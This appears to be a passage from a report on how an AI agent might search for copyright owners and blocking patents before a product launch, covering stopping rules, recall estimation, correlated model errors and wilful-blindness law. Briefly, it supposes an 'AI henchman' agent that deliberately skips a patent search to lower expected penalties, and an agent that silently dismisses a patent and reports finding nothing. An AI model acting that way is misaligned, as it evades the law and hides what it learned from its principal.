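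Libraries have made the same unsupported inference elsewhere. The Center for Media and Social Impact's *Report on Orphan Works Challenges* (2017) describes the risk of using orphan works as very low because most of them "likely have no owner", and adds that some institutions that put such collections online received few complaints. The claim about ownership is legally doubtful, since copyright is property and normally passes to someone when its owner dies, whether or not the heir knows. The report may mean only that nobody will come forward. The small number of complaints is consistent with that reading, but it could equally mean that owners never heard about the use. Salamanca's son had not heard of the HathiTrust project until the Guild called. An agent therefore cannot conclude from a low rate of complaints that there is nobody to ask.

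Defenders of the project also pointed to how obscure the books were. *Abuse of trust?* (Kolowich, 2011) quotes a library association official who found that one library's copy of *The Lost Country* had not left the shelf since 1993. Its obscurity is a good reason to want the book online, but has no bearing on whether Salamanca owned the copyright.

Some users asked the Copyright Office to treat a work as an orphan if they had found the owner but got no reply. The Office refused, and Sigall explained that an owner's right to say no includes the right to ignore the question. So if the agent traces the Salina photographer's daughter and she doesn't answer its letters, it has to record "owner found, no permission". For the unmarked prints, the most it could record is that it found no owner in certain sources by a certain date.

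### Which side should do the searching

All these rules assume that the user must do the searching. Chiang (2013), in *The Reciprocity of Search*, questions that assumption for patents. Mulligan and Lee are among many critics who doubt that manufacturers can find every patent that binds them. Chiang replies that these critics count only the effort of manufacturers searching for patent owners. Patent owners can also search for manufacturers, and either search can lead to a licence negotiation.

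Chiang takes the idea from the economics of accidents. The economist Ronald Coase observed that when a car hits a pedestrian, either of them could have prevented it, though people tend to blame the driver. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi added that the law should put the duty on whoever can take precautions more cheaply. If a few large companies dominate an industry and thousands of little-known people own patents in it, the owners can find the companies far more easily than the companies can find them. Chiang would therefore give manufacturers a "contributory search" defence, under which a court would decide afterwards which side could have searched more cheaply. Neither side would know the answer in advance, so both would have a reason to make the searches that are cheap for them. No statute provides for such a defence. As a more practical step, Chiang suggests stricter enforcement of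 an existing US rule that patent owners who sell a patented product must give notice of the patent before they can collect damages.

The search has to come before the use because bargaining afterwards favors the owner. Chiang gives the example of a house built on somebody else's land. Once the house is built, the landowner can charge for it as well as the land. Likewise, if the company has already printed 5,000 booklets, the owner of one photograph can ask for a price that reflects the cost of pulping them.

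Old photographs are much harder for the agent to trace than for the photographer's family to recognise. The agent may never find out who took an unmarked picture of a barn, while the photographer's granddaughter would recognise the barn immediately. But she cannot look for a booklet she has never heard of. If the company publishes a list of the pictures it intends to use, she can search that list, so part of the search is done by someone who can do it more easily.

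In 2006 the Copyright Office rejected a public register of intended uses, partly because a written description of an untitled photograph would help few owners. Sigall also reported a worry that owners would have to keep checking the register. By 2015 the Office had changed its mind, and Amer and Weston proposed that each user file a notice describing the work, where they found it and how they had searched. The notice was mainly meant to let owners discover that somebody thought their work was an orphan. Documentary film-makers objected that other users might see the entry and skip their own search.

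An entry like "barn with windmill, about 1950" would still be nearly useless to the granddaughter. The list should show the pictures, but putting them online is itself a use that may need permission. The company might avoid displaying them by publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture, which an owner's software could match against the family's negatives.

Under present law, the list does not shift the duty to the owner. A company that hears nothing for 90 days still has no permission, even if Chiang would prefer a different rule. The list also works only if the right people see it. An elderly photographer's family will not be watching a sensor company's website, so the agent should send the list to the county historical society, the Salina newspaper and the firm that ran the estate sale.

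### A stopping rule for an agent

These standards and the HathiTrust failure suggest a rule that an agent could follow. It may stop searching for the owner of a work when four things are true:

1. It has consulted every source on a list written before the search began, and has followed each lead to an owner or a dead end.
2. It has searched again by a different method and found no owner that it missed before.
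3. It has published the intended use where likely owners will see it, and nobody has claimed the work within a set time, such as 90 days.
4. It has kept a record of the search, and another party has repeated part of it with the same results.

The agent has to write the list before it searches, because its principal wants to print and a searcher under that pressure can easily find a reason to skip the next source. For the booklet, the list might include an image search on the web, the Copyright Office's records, picture agencies' databases, the city directories for Salina, and the family whose estate it was. It should also include PLUS, a non-profit image registry that connects registries in 88 countries and can be searched by picture.

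The second search matters most when the first method tends to miss certain owners. Several people reviewed each HathiTrust book, but they all followed the same workflow, so they were likely to miss the same owners. The Guild got a different result by starting with the author instead of the book. For the photographs, the agent could search by image first, then start again from the place, asking who owned the farm and which photographers worked nearby. Running the same model twice with the same tools would not count as a second search. If the second search finds an owner the first one missed, the agent should repeat the first search for all forty pictures, because whatever went wrong may have affected the others. The overlap between the two searches' results can also help the agent estimate how many owners both missed.

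The record should be as detailed as the one for the agent's patent search, because describing the general procedure is not enough. Michigan had documented its workflow, and outsiders still found in minutes what it had missed. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann told Kolowich that the libraries had wasted a chance to produce a process "that could be demonstrated as trustworthy" and that Congress could have copied. The checker should have no stake in the booklet and should choose which pictures to test.

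An agent that has met all four conditions has established only that the methods it used found no owner by a certain date. Whether the company may then print is a separate decision. Amer and Weston would also require the search to be reasonably close in time to the use, so a reprint two years later would need a new search.

### Whether cheap machine search should raise the standard

An agent can now read digitised newspapers and directories that nobody would have paid a clerk to read for one photograph. If a diligent search is one that is reasonable in the circumstances, the standard should rise as searching becomes easier. A user who could have found the owner in five minutes has a poor excuse for not looking, even if the same search would once have taken four hours. Sigall gave changing technology as a reason not to prescribe fixed search steps, and Amer and Weston expected image registries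 to become more helpful as image recognition improved. On this view, a search that was diligent in 2011 might be negligent today, and owners would benefit from the higher standard.

There are good reasons to resist this, though. Adler and colleagues considered even the search process in the 2008 bill unworkable for some libraries. If the standard rises with the best available tools, a village archive without them may never meet it, and nobody can be sure that last year's search still counts. Machines also produce names faster than anyone can check them. If an agent finds two hundred possible heirs of a Salina photographer, somebody still has to write to them and wait for answers. Tracing those heirs also raises privacy problems, because it means compiling the addresses and family trees of strangers. And if a print has no markings and no copy online, searching the same sources further may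 achieve nothing.

There is a strong case for a higher standard in the automated part of a search, but only a weak one for the rest. If an agent can query a database for a few cents, cost is no excuse, so it should query every relevant database it can reach. The human effort should stay in proportion to the use, and a court or auditor should judge the search by the tools the user could reasonably have had when it was made. The Copyright Office's proposed statements of recommended practice could set that level and raise it periodically, with notice. For the booklet, this would mean matching all forty prints against every image collection the agent can reach, but writing to perhaps a dozen people in Kansas.

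## Estimating what the search missed

Suppose the agent's patent search finds nothing that blocks the sensor. A blocking patent may still exist, and the founder will want to know how likely that is. Heinz Mueller of the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property writes that clients generally expect a freedom-to-operate analysis to find no problems, while the searcher and the attorney probably expect some risk. He thinks the analysis should ideally let managers estimate that risk. The estimate requires elementary probability and evidence about how much searches miss. Most of that evidence comes from lawyers looking for documents they must hand over in litigation and from medical researchers looking for every study of a treatment.

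### What an empty search is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a blocking patent exists, and let r be the recall of the search, here the chance that it finds the patent if there is one. After an empty search, the probability that the patent exists is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

In 1,000 launches like this one, with p = 0.30 and r = 0.80, a blocking patent would exist in 300. The search would find it in 240 of those and miss it in 60. The other 700 launches would have no blocking patent, so 760 searches would find nothing, and 60 of those (7.9%) would have missed a patent. With a recall of 0.95, that share would fall to 2.1%.

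| Probability before the search | After an empty search, recall 50% | Recall 80% | Recall 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 16.7% |

The starting probability matters about as much as the quality of the search. The agent might think it 80% likely that one of the unmarked farm photographs is still under copyright, and expect its methods to trace the owner of such a print only one time in five. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 76%. The empty search is almost no evidence about the photograph, though it was fairly good evidence about the sensor.

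Residual legal risk also depends on the size of the harm. If the owner of a missed patent could recover $200,000, a 7.9% chance of having missed one means an expected loss of about $16,000. That figure covers only what the company would pay, not any harm to a right-holder who never finds out or cannot afford to sue.

### Where the starting probability comes from

Lawsuits are the easiest to count, but counting them underestimates p, because many owners never learn of an infringement or never sue over it. A better method would be to audit past products. Specialists could take fifty comparable devices and read every patent in the relevant classes for each. If they found a blocking patent for fifteen, p would be about 30%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. After an empty search with 80% recall, the chance that a blocking patent exists would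 then be about 7.9%, with a range of 4% to 14%. An agent that reports 7.9% without the range overstates its precision.

The agent could also ask a language model for a probability. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) treats such an answer as evidence of uncertain quality and gives it a weight between 0 and 1 before combining it with a starting estimate. Suppose the audit gives 30%, and a model that has read the product description puts the chance of a blocking patent at 90%. These are odds of 3 to 7 and 9 to 1. At full weight, the agent multiplies the odds to get 27 to 7, or 79%. At half weight, it takes the square root of the model's odds before multiplying and gets 9 to 7, or 56%.

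To choose the weight, a developer needs a record of how well the model's probabilities matched what happened. Dixon's test case is investment, where prices soon provide a rough check. In patent law, the developer may never learn whether a prediction was right, since most infringements never reach a court, and would have to calibrate the model on audited products instead.

### When several constraints may apply

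A launch can breach more than one constraint. Let λ be the number the agent expects to apply, and h the share of them that are not yet public, such as secret patent applications that the office will later grant. The search misses all of those, plus a share 1 − r of the public ones. If constraints arise and escape the search independently of one another, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − exp(−λ[h + (1 − h)(1 − r)])

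where exp(−x) is the probability that something expected to happen x times on average does not happen at all. With λ = 3, h = 0.05 and r = 0.9:

- share missed: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145
- expected number missed: 3 × 0.145 = 0.435
- chance of missing at least one: 1 − exp(−0.435) = 35%

Even a perfect search of everything public leaves 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 expected misses and a 14% chance of at least one. Spending more on the search cannot reduce that chance, but waiting for applications to be published can.

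The assumption that misses are independent fits patents poorly. One owner often holds several patents that share a description and unusual vocabulary, so a search that misses one tends to miss them all. If misses always came in threes, the same average would give a 13.5% chance of any miss, but the company would face three patents whenever one occurred.

Medical searches show the same clustering. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three search filters on the trials included in 105 systematic reviews, which are studies that try to gather all the research on a question. The broadest filter found 1,422 of 1,456 trials, or 98%. If the 34 misses had fallen evenly and independently across the reviews, about 29 reviews would have lost at least one trial. Only 19 did, and one of them lost ten, partly because some reviews include many more trials than others. The formula therefore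 probably overstates the chance of missing at least one constraint and understates how many constraints a bad search misses.

The agent should also revise λ when the results come in, because a longer list of known constraints usually means that more are missing. Suppose it expected three constraints and the search found seven. Based on that count alone, the true number is closer to 7 ÷ (0.95 × 0.9) = 8.2, and the chance that the search missed at least one rises from 35% to about 70%.

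### Average recall and the recall of one search

The r in these formulas describes one search, while published figures are usually averages. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that searching three medical databases together could retrieve 96% of the references that a set of reviews had included. But an individual review had a 30% or 33% chance of losing more than 5% of its references, depending on the third database. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* looked at nine reviews whose searches of two databases found 85% of the included studies overall, with recall for individual reviews ranging from 60% to 100%. One review's searches missed 14 of its 51 studies, although all 14 were in the databases.

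Recall also seems to fall when there is more to find. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), language models looked for security flaws in programs. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws in C files that had one each, but only 46% in files that had nine. The models tended to stop after a few finds. They are old now, but newer agents show a similar pattern with patents. In the freedom-to-operate test by Hu and colleagues, the agent with the best average recall per case, 75.4%, found only 65.6% of all the patents in the test. The second figure gives more weight to cases with several patents, so the agent must have done worse on those. An agent that searches for each feature of the sensor separately, starting afresh each time, should have less of this problem.

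A developer can measure recall on items already known to be relevant, as Michigan could have done with books whose owners it knew. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes document reviewers' version of this, called the target method. The reviewers draw documents at random until they have, say, ten relevant ones. They then start the search without giving the software those ten, and stop when it has found them all.

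A search that finds all ten of ten known items could still miss about a quarter of what exists, since a search with 74% recall would find all ten about one time in twenty. Finding all of a hundred known items would put recall above 97%, at 95% confidence. These estimates assume that the known items are as hard to find as the rest, but they are usually easier. For instance, a photographer whose name is in a registry is easier to trace than one who never signed a print.

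### Comparing two searches

An agent can also estimate recall without known answers. Biologists who want to count the fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. They use the share of marked fish in the second batch to estimate what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of patients, and software engineers with the defects that two inspectors find.

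Suppose one search finds 20 constraints on the sensor and a second finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of everything, its own 15 must be 60% of the total, so the total is 25:

20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) derives this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, before adapting it to count deaths in Gaza. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version corrected for small numbers, which here gives an estimated total of (21 × 16 ÷ 13) − 1 = 24.8. The two searches together found 23 different constraints, so they missed about two, and their joint recall is about 92%.

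The estimate assumes that the two searches miss things independently, but searches by similar models do not. They pick similar keywords and skip the same oddly worded patents, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the formula underestimates the total. In the worst case, some constraints are invisible to both searches. If 40 constraints apply and 15 of them are invisible in this way, the searches could still find 20 and 15 constraints, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 25. The agent would report 92% recall when its actual recall was 58%.

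Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error. Applied to searches that miss shares a and b of the constraints, with a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose that 100 constraints apply, the two searches have recalls of 80% and 60%, and ρ is 0.3. If their misses were independent, both would miss 8 constraints. With the correlation, both miss 14. Both also find 54 constraints instead of 48, so the estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 54 = 89. This is only 11% too low, but the searches have found 86 constraints between them, so the agent concludes that about 3 are missing when 14 are.

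A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for language models, at least on the task Gorbett and colleagues studied, in which two models judged whether simple claims were true. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activations, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Switching families did little to reduce shared errors, since two models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. The agent's second search should therefore use a different method, not just a different model.

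The estimate can also come out too high. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and create a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again. An agent makes a similar mistake if it fails to recognise that a US patent on one list and its German counterpart on the other cover the same invention. To count inventions, it has to merge such patents before comparing the lists. Irrelevant patents that only one search returns inflate the estimate in the same way.

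Finally, the method requires a closed population, one that stays the same between the two searches, but the law keeps changing. Patent offices publish new applications every week, and applications that are still secret cannot appear on either list. The estimate therefore covers at most the constraints that were public when both searches ran.

### Sampling what the search rejected

An agent could instead draw a random sample of the documents that the search discarded and read them carefully. Lawyers who review documents for litigation call the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones "elusion", as *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains. If none of n sampled documents is relevant, the true share is at most

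1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. For 300 documents the limit is about 1%. That would be impressive in an opinion poll, but in a pool of 10,000 rejected patents, 1% is 100 patents. If the search had found 20 relevant patents, its recall could be as low as 20 out of 120, or 17%.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) calculates how much reading a stronger guarantee would take. By its formula, ruling out ten or more missed patents in that pool requires reading a sample of about 2,600 documents and finding no missed patents among them. Ruling out even one requires a sample of 9,500, nearly the whole pool. The paper also proves that no other way of choosing documents can do much better. Reading only the documents that the search returned, however many there are, puts no useful upper limit on how many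 patents it missed.

Estimating recall this way also requires a sample with enough relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that the sample must grow as relevant documents become rarer. By the usual formula, estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents. If one document in a hundred is relevant, a reviewer must read about 38,500 to find them. A lawsuit over a large company's emails may involve 385 relevant documents, but a moisture sensor has fewer blocking patents than that. A developer can therefore measure an agent's recall well only by pooling many products, and again the average may not describe the next search.

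Reviewers often use an easier rule and stop after a run of irrelevant documents, such as 50 or 200. Bron and colleagues report that this often gives low recall or saves little work. The software shows the documents most likely to be relevant first and the oddly worded ones last, so such a run is not a random sample. Re-estimating recall as the review goes on and stopping the first time the estimate passes the target is also risky, because that estimate is often too high by chance.

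*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) explains that reviewers aim for a fixed recall because stopping rules grew out of litigation, where a party may have to show that it handed over a given share of the relevant documents. The paper proposes instead weighing the cost of reading more against the value of what might turn up. Under the costs it tested, this usually gave better results than fixed recall targets in medical reviews and in searches for earlier inventions. A fixed target suits a product launch even less, because one missed patent can stop sales however many others the agent found.

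The sampling bound is exact, but only under conditions that the law often violates:

- **The pool has to contain the constraint.** A sample of rejected patents cannot include a secret application, the unregistered copyright in a photograph or a promise the founder made to a former employer.
- **The search has to stay fixed.** If the sample turns up a missed patent and the agent improves its keywords in response, it needs a fresh sample to test the improved search.
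- **The reader has to judge each document correctly.** If the reader recognises only three in four relevant patents, the 1% limit becomes 1.3%, and 100 possible misses become 133. For a rule that turns on what is "reasonable", nobody can be sure of the correct label until a court decides.

If reading a patent costs only ten cents, though, an agent can skip the sampling and read all 10,000 for $1,000.

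### Kinds of law nobody thought to look for

An agent might search patents and radio rules thoroughly but never think of German packaging law. To estimate how many kinds of constraint are missing from its list, it can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose the agent collects 200 enforcement notices against makers of similar devices and sorts them by the kind of rule each maker broke. It finds 30 kinds, 14 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next notice will involve a new kind is 7%, which is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of notices (14 ÷ 200). The reasoning is that if one notice were removed at random, its kind would be missing from the other 199 only if it had appeared once, and that is true of 14 of the 200 notices.

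The same counts give a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen twice. With 14 kinds seen once and seven seen twice, the minimum is 14² ÷ (2 × 7) = 14 unseen kinds. Bron and colleagues used versions of this estimator to decide when to stop a document review. They trained several models to find relevant documents and used the overlap in the results to estimate how many were still unseen. In simulations, their rule did well on several collections.

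Both estimates describe the process that produced the sample. Enforcement notices cover only the rules that agencies choose to enforce, so they may never include a dormant rule and will not include a statute that took effect last month. A 7% chance that the next notice is of a new kind therefore does not mean that the sensor has a 7% chance of breaking an unknown kind of rule. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If nearly half the kinds on the list have appeared only once, the list is far from complete, and the agent should search new places before returning to familiar ones.

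### Missing a constraint and misreading one

An agent can also find the right patent and wrongly dismiss it. Hu and colleagues scored finding and flagging separately. GPT-5.6-Sol, running in a harness called OpenClaw, returned 68.3% of the infringed patents in the average case but marked only 47.4% as high risk. In another harness, Claude Code, the same model returned slightly fewer, 65.9%, but marked 61.5% as high risk, so a company that compared the two agents only on patents found would have picked the one that flagged fewer.

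The first formula accounts for misreading if r is the chance that the agent both finds the patent and recognises it. If p is 30% and the agent in OpenClaw reports no blocking patent, there is still an 18% chance that one exists. The chance would be 12% if the agent never misread anything.

Search errors and screening errors need different remedies. *Modular literature review* describes 29 extra searches that researchers ran to test a large review. The searches found four records that the review would probably have missed. One had been in the original results, but a screener had wrongly judged it ineligible. Two others lacked the details the reviewers were looking for, and the last was an ongoing study that the original search had missed for no apparent reason. A better search might have caught the ongoing study, but the record that the screener rejected needed a second reader.

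Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to catch some misreadings without a lawyer. The agent asks two models whether a patent claim covers the sensor and, separately, whether it does not. A model that answers yes to both questions is wrong on one of them. If both models answer yes to both questions for 6 patents in 100, they share an error on at least 6% of the patents. This is only a minimum, because the check misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the statements that a pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only that at least 11% were.

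Small chances of misreading also add up. If the agent has found ten rules that apply to the sensor and has an independent 3% chance of misreading each, the chance that it has misread at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%. For vague standards, "misreading" means that a court would later disagree with the agent's reading, so the 3% is a forecast of what judges and juries would decide, and more searching will not improve it much.

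### A million actions by copies of one agent

A 1% risk of breaking the law is small for a person who takes it once, but an AI agent may take it a million times because a developer can run many copies at once. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach reaches 50% after 69 actions and 99% after 459. After a million actions, the expected number of breaches is 10,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that.

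Keeping the chance of even one legal breach in a million actions below 5% would require a risk of about one in 20 million per action. Confirming a risk that low by sampling would take nearly 60 million test cases without a breach. No developer can establish such a figure for legal risk in general, and an agent used at this scale will break some laws by accident.

But copies of one agent do not make independent errors. Suppose every copy reads the same rule on shipping lithium batteries, and there is a 1% chance that the model misunderstands it. Then there is a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of a million. The expected number is still 10,000. A company can budget for a steady 10,000 small breaches and compensate the people affected, but a million on the same day could overwhelm the courts, the insurers and whoever the rule was meant to protect.

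Even a weak correlation between copies' errors makes the number of breaches much more variable. If errors are independent, the number of breaches in a million actions typically varies by about 100 either way. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of just 0.01, it typically varies by about 10,000, which is as large as the expected number. On any one question of law, the errors of copies that share a model, instructions and a legal database are likely to be much more correlated than that.

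Shared errors also make testing misleading. If 300 copies all comply with the battery rule but rely on the same reading of it, the developer has tested one reading 300 times. This is weaker evidence than the sample of 300 that put elusion below 1%, because the useful sample size is the number of different legal questions in the test.

A developer might have other models check the agent's reading, but this helps less when models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%.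 The 5.2% comes from just 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain, but there are clearly some questions that every model gets wrong, and adding another model would probably not change that. If the same is true of legal questions, agreement among many models is weak evidence on the points where all of them are likely to be wrong.

Shared errors have one advantage, because a developer can correct them all at once. If a million copies of an agent misread the battery rule in the same way, one lawyer who checks that reading can prevent every later breach. With a thousand human shipping clerks who misread it in their own ways, somebody has to find and retrain each of them. So it makes sense to spend expert time on the readings that the most copies rely on, before those copies start work.

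## How knowing about a rule changes liability

Under US law, a company that reads patents before a launch can pay more in damages than one that doesn't. A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, but a court can triple the damages if the infringement was wilful, and the patent's owner will struggle to prove wilfulness if the company did not know the patent existed. Many companies have therefore told their engineers not to read patents. An AI agent that tried only to minimise penalties might avoid reading them too.

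### When courts can triple the damages

Section 284 of the Patent Act lets a court award up to three times the damages but does not say when it should. In *Seagate* (2007), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, required a patent owner seeking these increased damages to prove two things by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally use. The infringer had to have acted despite an objectively high likelihood that it was infringing a valid patent, and that risk had to be either known to the infringer or obvious. The first requirement did not depend on what the infringer was thinking, so a company could copy a product and still avoid triple damages if its lawyers came up with a reasonable defence after it was sued.

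The medical device maker Zimmer benefited from this rule. A jury found that it had wilfully infringed a competitor's patents on a spray gun for cleaning tissue during surgery, after hearing testimony that Zimmer had all but told its designers to copy the competitor's products. The trial judge tripled the damages from $76.1 million to more than $228 million. The Federal Circuit cancelled the increase because Zimmer had raised reasonable defences at trial.

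The Supreme Court rejected the *Seagate* test in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016). It held that culpability depends on what the infringer knew when it acted, so a defence that its lawyers think of later does not protect it. Patent owners also no longer need clear and convincing evidence to win higher damages. But the Court reserved those damages for egregious cases, and Justice Breyer added in a concurrence that knowing about the patent "and nothing more" does not justify them. If the agent finds a patent, compares it with the sensor and reasonably concludes that the sensor lacks an element that the patent claims, the company would probably not face triple damages, even if a court later disagreed. The risk would be much greater if the agent found the patent and nobody did anything about it.

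The company does not have to pay a lawyer to confirm the agent's conclusion. In 1983 the Federal Circuit imposed a duty to get legal advice before starting anything that might infringe. Congress responded with section 298, which bars a patent owner from using a company's failure to get such advice as proof of wilfulness. Breyer cited estimates that a legal opinion costs from tens of thousands of dollars to $100,000 per patent, and thought that an engineer at a small firm might reasonably decide without one.

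The company may also learn about the competitor's application on salty soil after the launch, if the agent's repeat search in December 2027 finds it. Goracke (2026) writes in *It's About What You Know* that knowing about a pending application is usually not enough for a wilfulness claim. However, a federal court in Texas recently let claims go ahead where the defendant allegedly knew of applications that became patents before the lawsuit. The agent's watch list could therefore become evidence against the company if the company kept selling the same sensor after the office granted the patent.

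### Wilful blindness

Avoiding knowledge of a patent does not always prevent liability. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Pentalpha, the maker of the copied deep fryer, had induced its customers to infringe. Pentalpha had not told its patent attorney about the copying. Inducement, unlike direct infringement, requires knowledge that the customers' acts infringe a patent. The sensor company could face the same charge if someone had patented a method of watering crops by salt-corrected readings, because farmers would carry out the method on the company's instructions.

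The Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately act to avoid learning it. Someone who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is only reckless, and someone who should have known of it but did not is only negligent. Pentalpha had copied a fryer bought in Hong Kong, which carried no US patent markings. Its president held US patents himself and knew that products for overseas markets usually lack such markings. The Court could think of no reason for not telling the attorney that the fryer was a copy, except to make a later denial plausible.

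An agent that estimates a 30% chance of a blocking patent and skips the search is probably not wilfully blind, though the Court gave no figure for a "high probability". The agent might be wilfully blind if the engineers had copied the salt correction from a rival's probe marked "patent pending".

### Copyright damages

Infringement under US copyright law also requires no knowledge, but the damages depend on it. Instead of proving a loss, an owner can ask for statutory damages, which a court sets within fixed limits. The U.S. Code (2024) gives the limits per work, and the last column applies them to the six stamped photographs.

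| Infringer's state of mind | Per work | Six photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware, with no reason to believe it was infringing | As little as $200 | As little as $1,200 |
| Neither innocent nor wilful | $750 to $30,000 | $4,500 to $180,000 |
| Wilful | Up to $150,000 | Up to $900,000 |

The infringer has to prove innocence, and the owner has to prove wilfulness. According to the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for creators, nobody can claim innocence if the work carries a proper copyright notice. The owner can normally get statutory damages only if the work was registered before the infringement began. Many old farm photographs would not have been registered in time, so the family would have to prove an actual loss.

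Ignorance helps less here than in patent law. The studio's stamp on the back of the print gives anyone who sees it reason to suspect that somebody owns the copyright, so the company could hardly claim innocence because it hadn't searched. But if the agent traces the photographer's daughter, writes to her, gets no answer and prints the photograph anyway, the letter would be good evidence of wilfulness.

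Knowledge matters less for those who only provide a service that others use to infringe. Copyright law, unlike patent law, has no statute on this kind of liability (Crouch, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, 2026). In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox, which had kept serving customers it knew were infringing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider is now liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. By that reasoning, an AI developer would probably not be liable for the booklet merely because it knew that some customers used its agents to copy photographs.

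### Why companies told engineers not to read patents

In a 2007 talk, the legal scholar Mark Lemley said that managers and lawyers told engineers not to read patents, so as not to put the company on notice, according to notes by Tushnet (2007), *Mark A. Lemley, Stanford, Ignoring Patents*. He said companies also launched products without searching for patents and dealt with threatening letters when they came. In the article that followed, *Ignoring Patents*, Lemley (2007) suggested that this habit may be what stops the patent system from crushing innovation in industries like IT, where one product has many patented components. He called it a workaround, and far from the best solution.

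In a more recent survey by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, reported by Stanford Law School, 37% of researchers in electronics and software said they had been told not to read patents. Fear of being found to infringe wilfully was greater there than in biotechnology and chemistry. Mulligan and Lee argue instead that software firms ignore patents because finding the relevant ones costs too much. The survey fits both explanations, since chemical patents are also the easiest to search. Cheap AI search should help to distinguish between them, because if companies still refuse to look when reading a patent costs ten cents, cost is not the main reason.

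IPBiz's *Putnam and Tepperman revisit rational ignorance* (2004) argued that telling employees not to read competitors' patents is hardly a reasonable way to avoid infringing them. The Federal Circuit had just reaffirmed a duty to take care not to infringe "known" patents, which gave companies a reason to avoid learning about them. Such a policy may no longer be safe. In *Motiva v. HTC* (2019), a federal judge in Texas allowed a case to proceed on the theory that a no-reading policy could itself amount to wilful blindness.

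### When not searching is cheapest

Information normally cannot make a decision worse, because the person who has it can ignore it. Triple damages for patent infringement are an exception, because a company that ignores a patent it has read risks a larger penalty than one that never read it.

Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of a blocking patent, that a search would find it 80% of the time and that the owner could recover $200,000. Suppose also that an owner successfully sues over one infringement in ten, that redesigning the sensor would cost $30,000 and that courts always triple the damages if the company knew. Leaving out the cost of the search itself, the choices compare like this:

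| What the company does | Expected cost | Chance of infringing |
|---|---|---|
| Does not search | $6,000 | 30% |
| Searches, and redesigns if it finds a patent | $8,400 | 6% |
| Searches, and launches whatever it finds | $15,600 | 30% |

An AI henchman would not search. Without triple damages, searching and launching anyway would cost $6,000, the same as not searching. A law-following agent would care about the chance of infringing, shown in the last column, which the company can cut from 30% to 6% for an extra $2,400.

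The example exaggerates how often courts triple damages. The henchman's choice also depends on how often owners sue. If owners won damages half the time, not searching would cost $30,000, while searching and redesigning would cost $13,200, so even a henchman would search.

### Whether the principal knows what the agent read

If the agent emails the founder about a patent and the founder reads the email, the company knows about the patent. It is harder to say what the company knows if the agent reads 10,000 patents overnight, wrongly dismisses one and reports only that it found nothing.

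The law usually treats a company as knowing what its human employees learn through their work. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes a narrower approach, the identification doctrine, which counts only the knowledge of people who are the company's "directing mind and will". Neither a search agent nor a junior clerk would normally qualify.

It is unclear whether either approach extends to software. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that legal agency requires the agent to agree to act under the principal's control, and that the law disciplines human agents with penalties that software cannot suffer. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, adds that AI agents may have hidden principals besides the user, a situation existing agency law handles poorly. If an agent's developer also influences what the agent does, a court would have to decide whether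 to attribute the agent's knowledge to the developer, the sensor company or both.

A court could avoid these difficulties by treating the agent's files as the company's own records. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an old rule that a corporation has notice of what its records contain. But *Halo* concerns culpability, so a judge might accept that the company had notice of the patent and still refuse to triple the damages because no person had seen the patent. US courts do not yet appear to have ruled on whether what an AI agent reads counts as its principal's knowledge.

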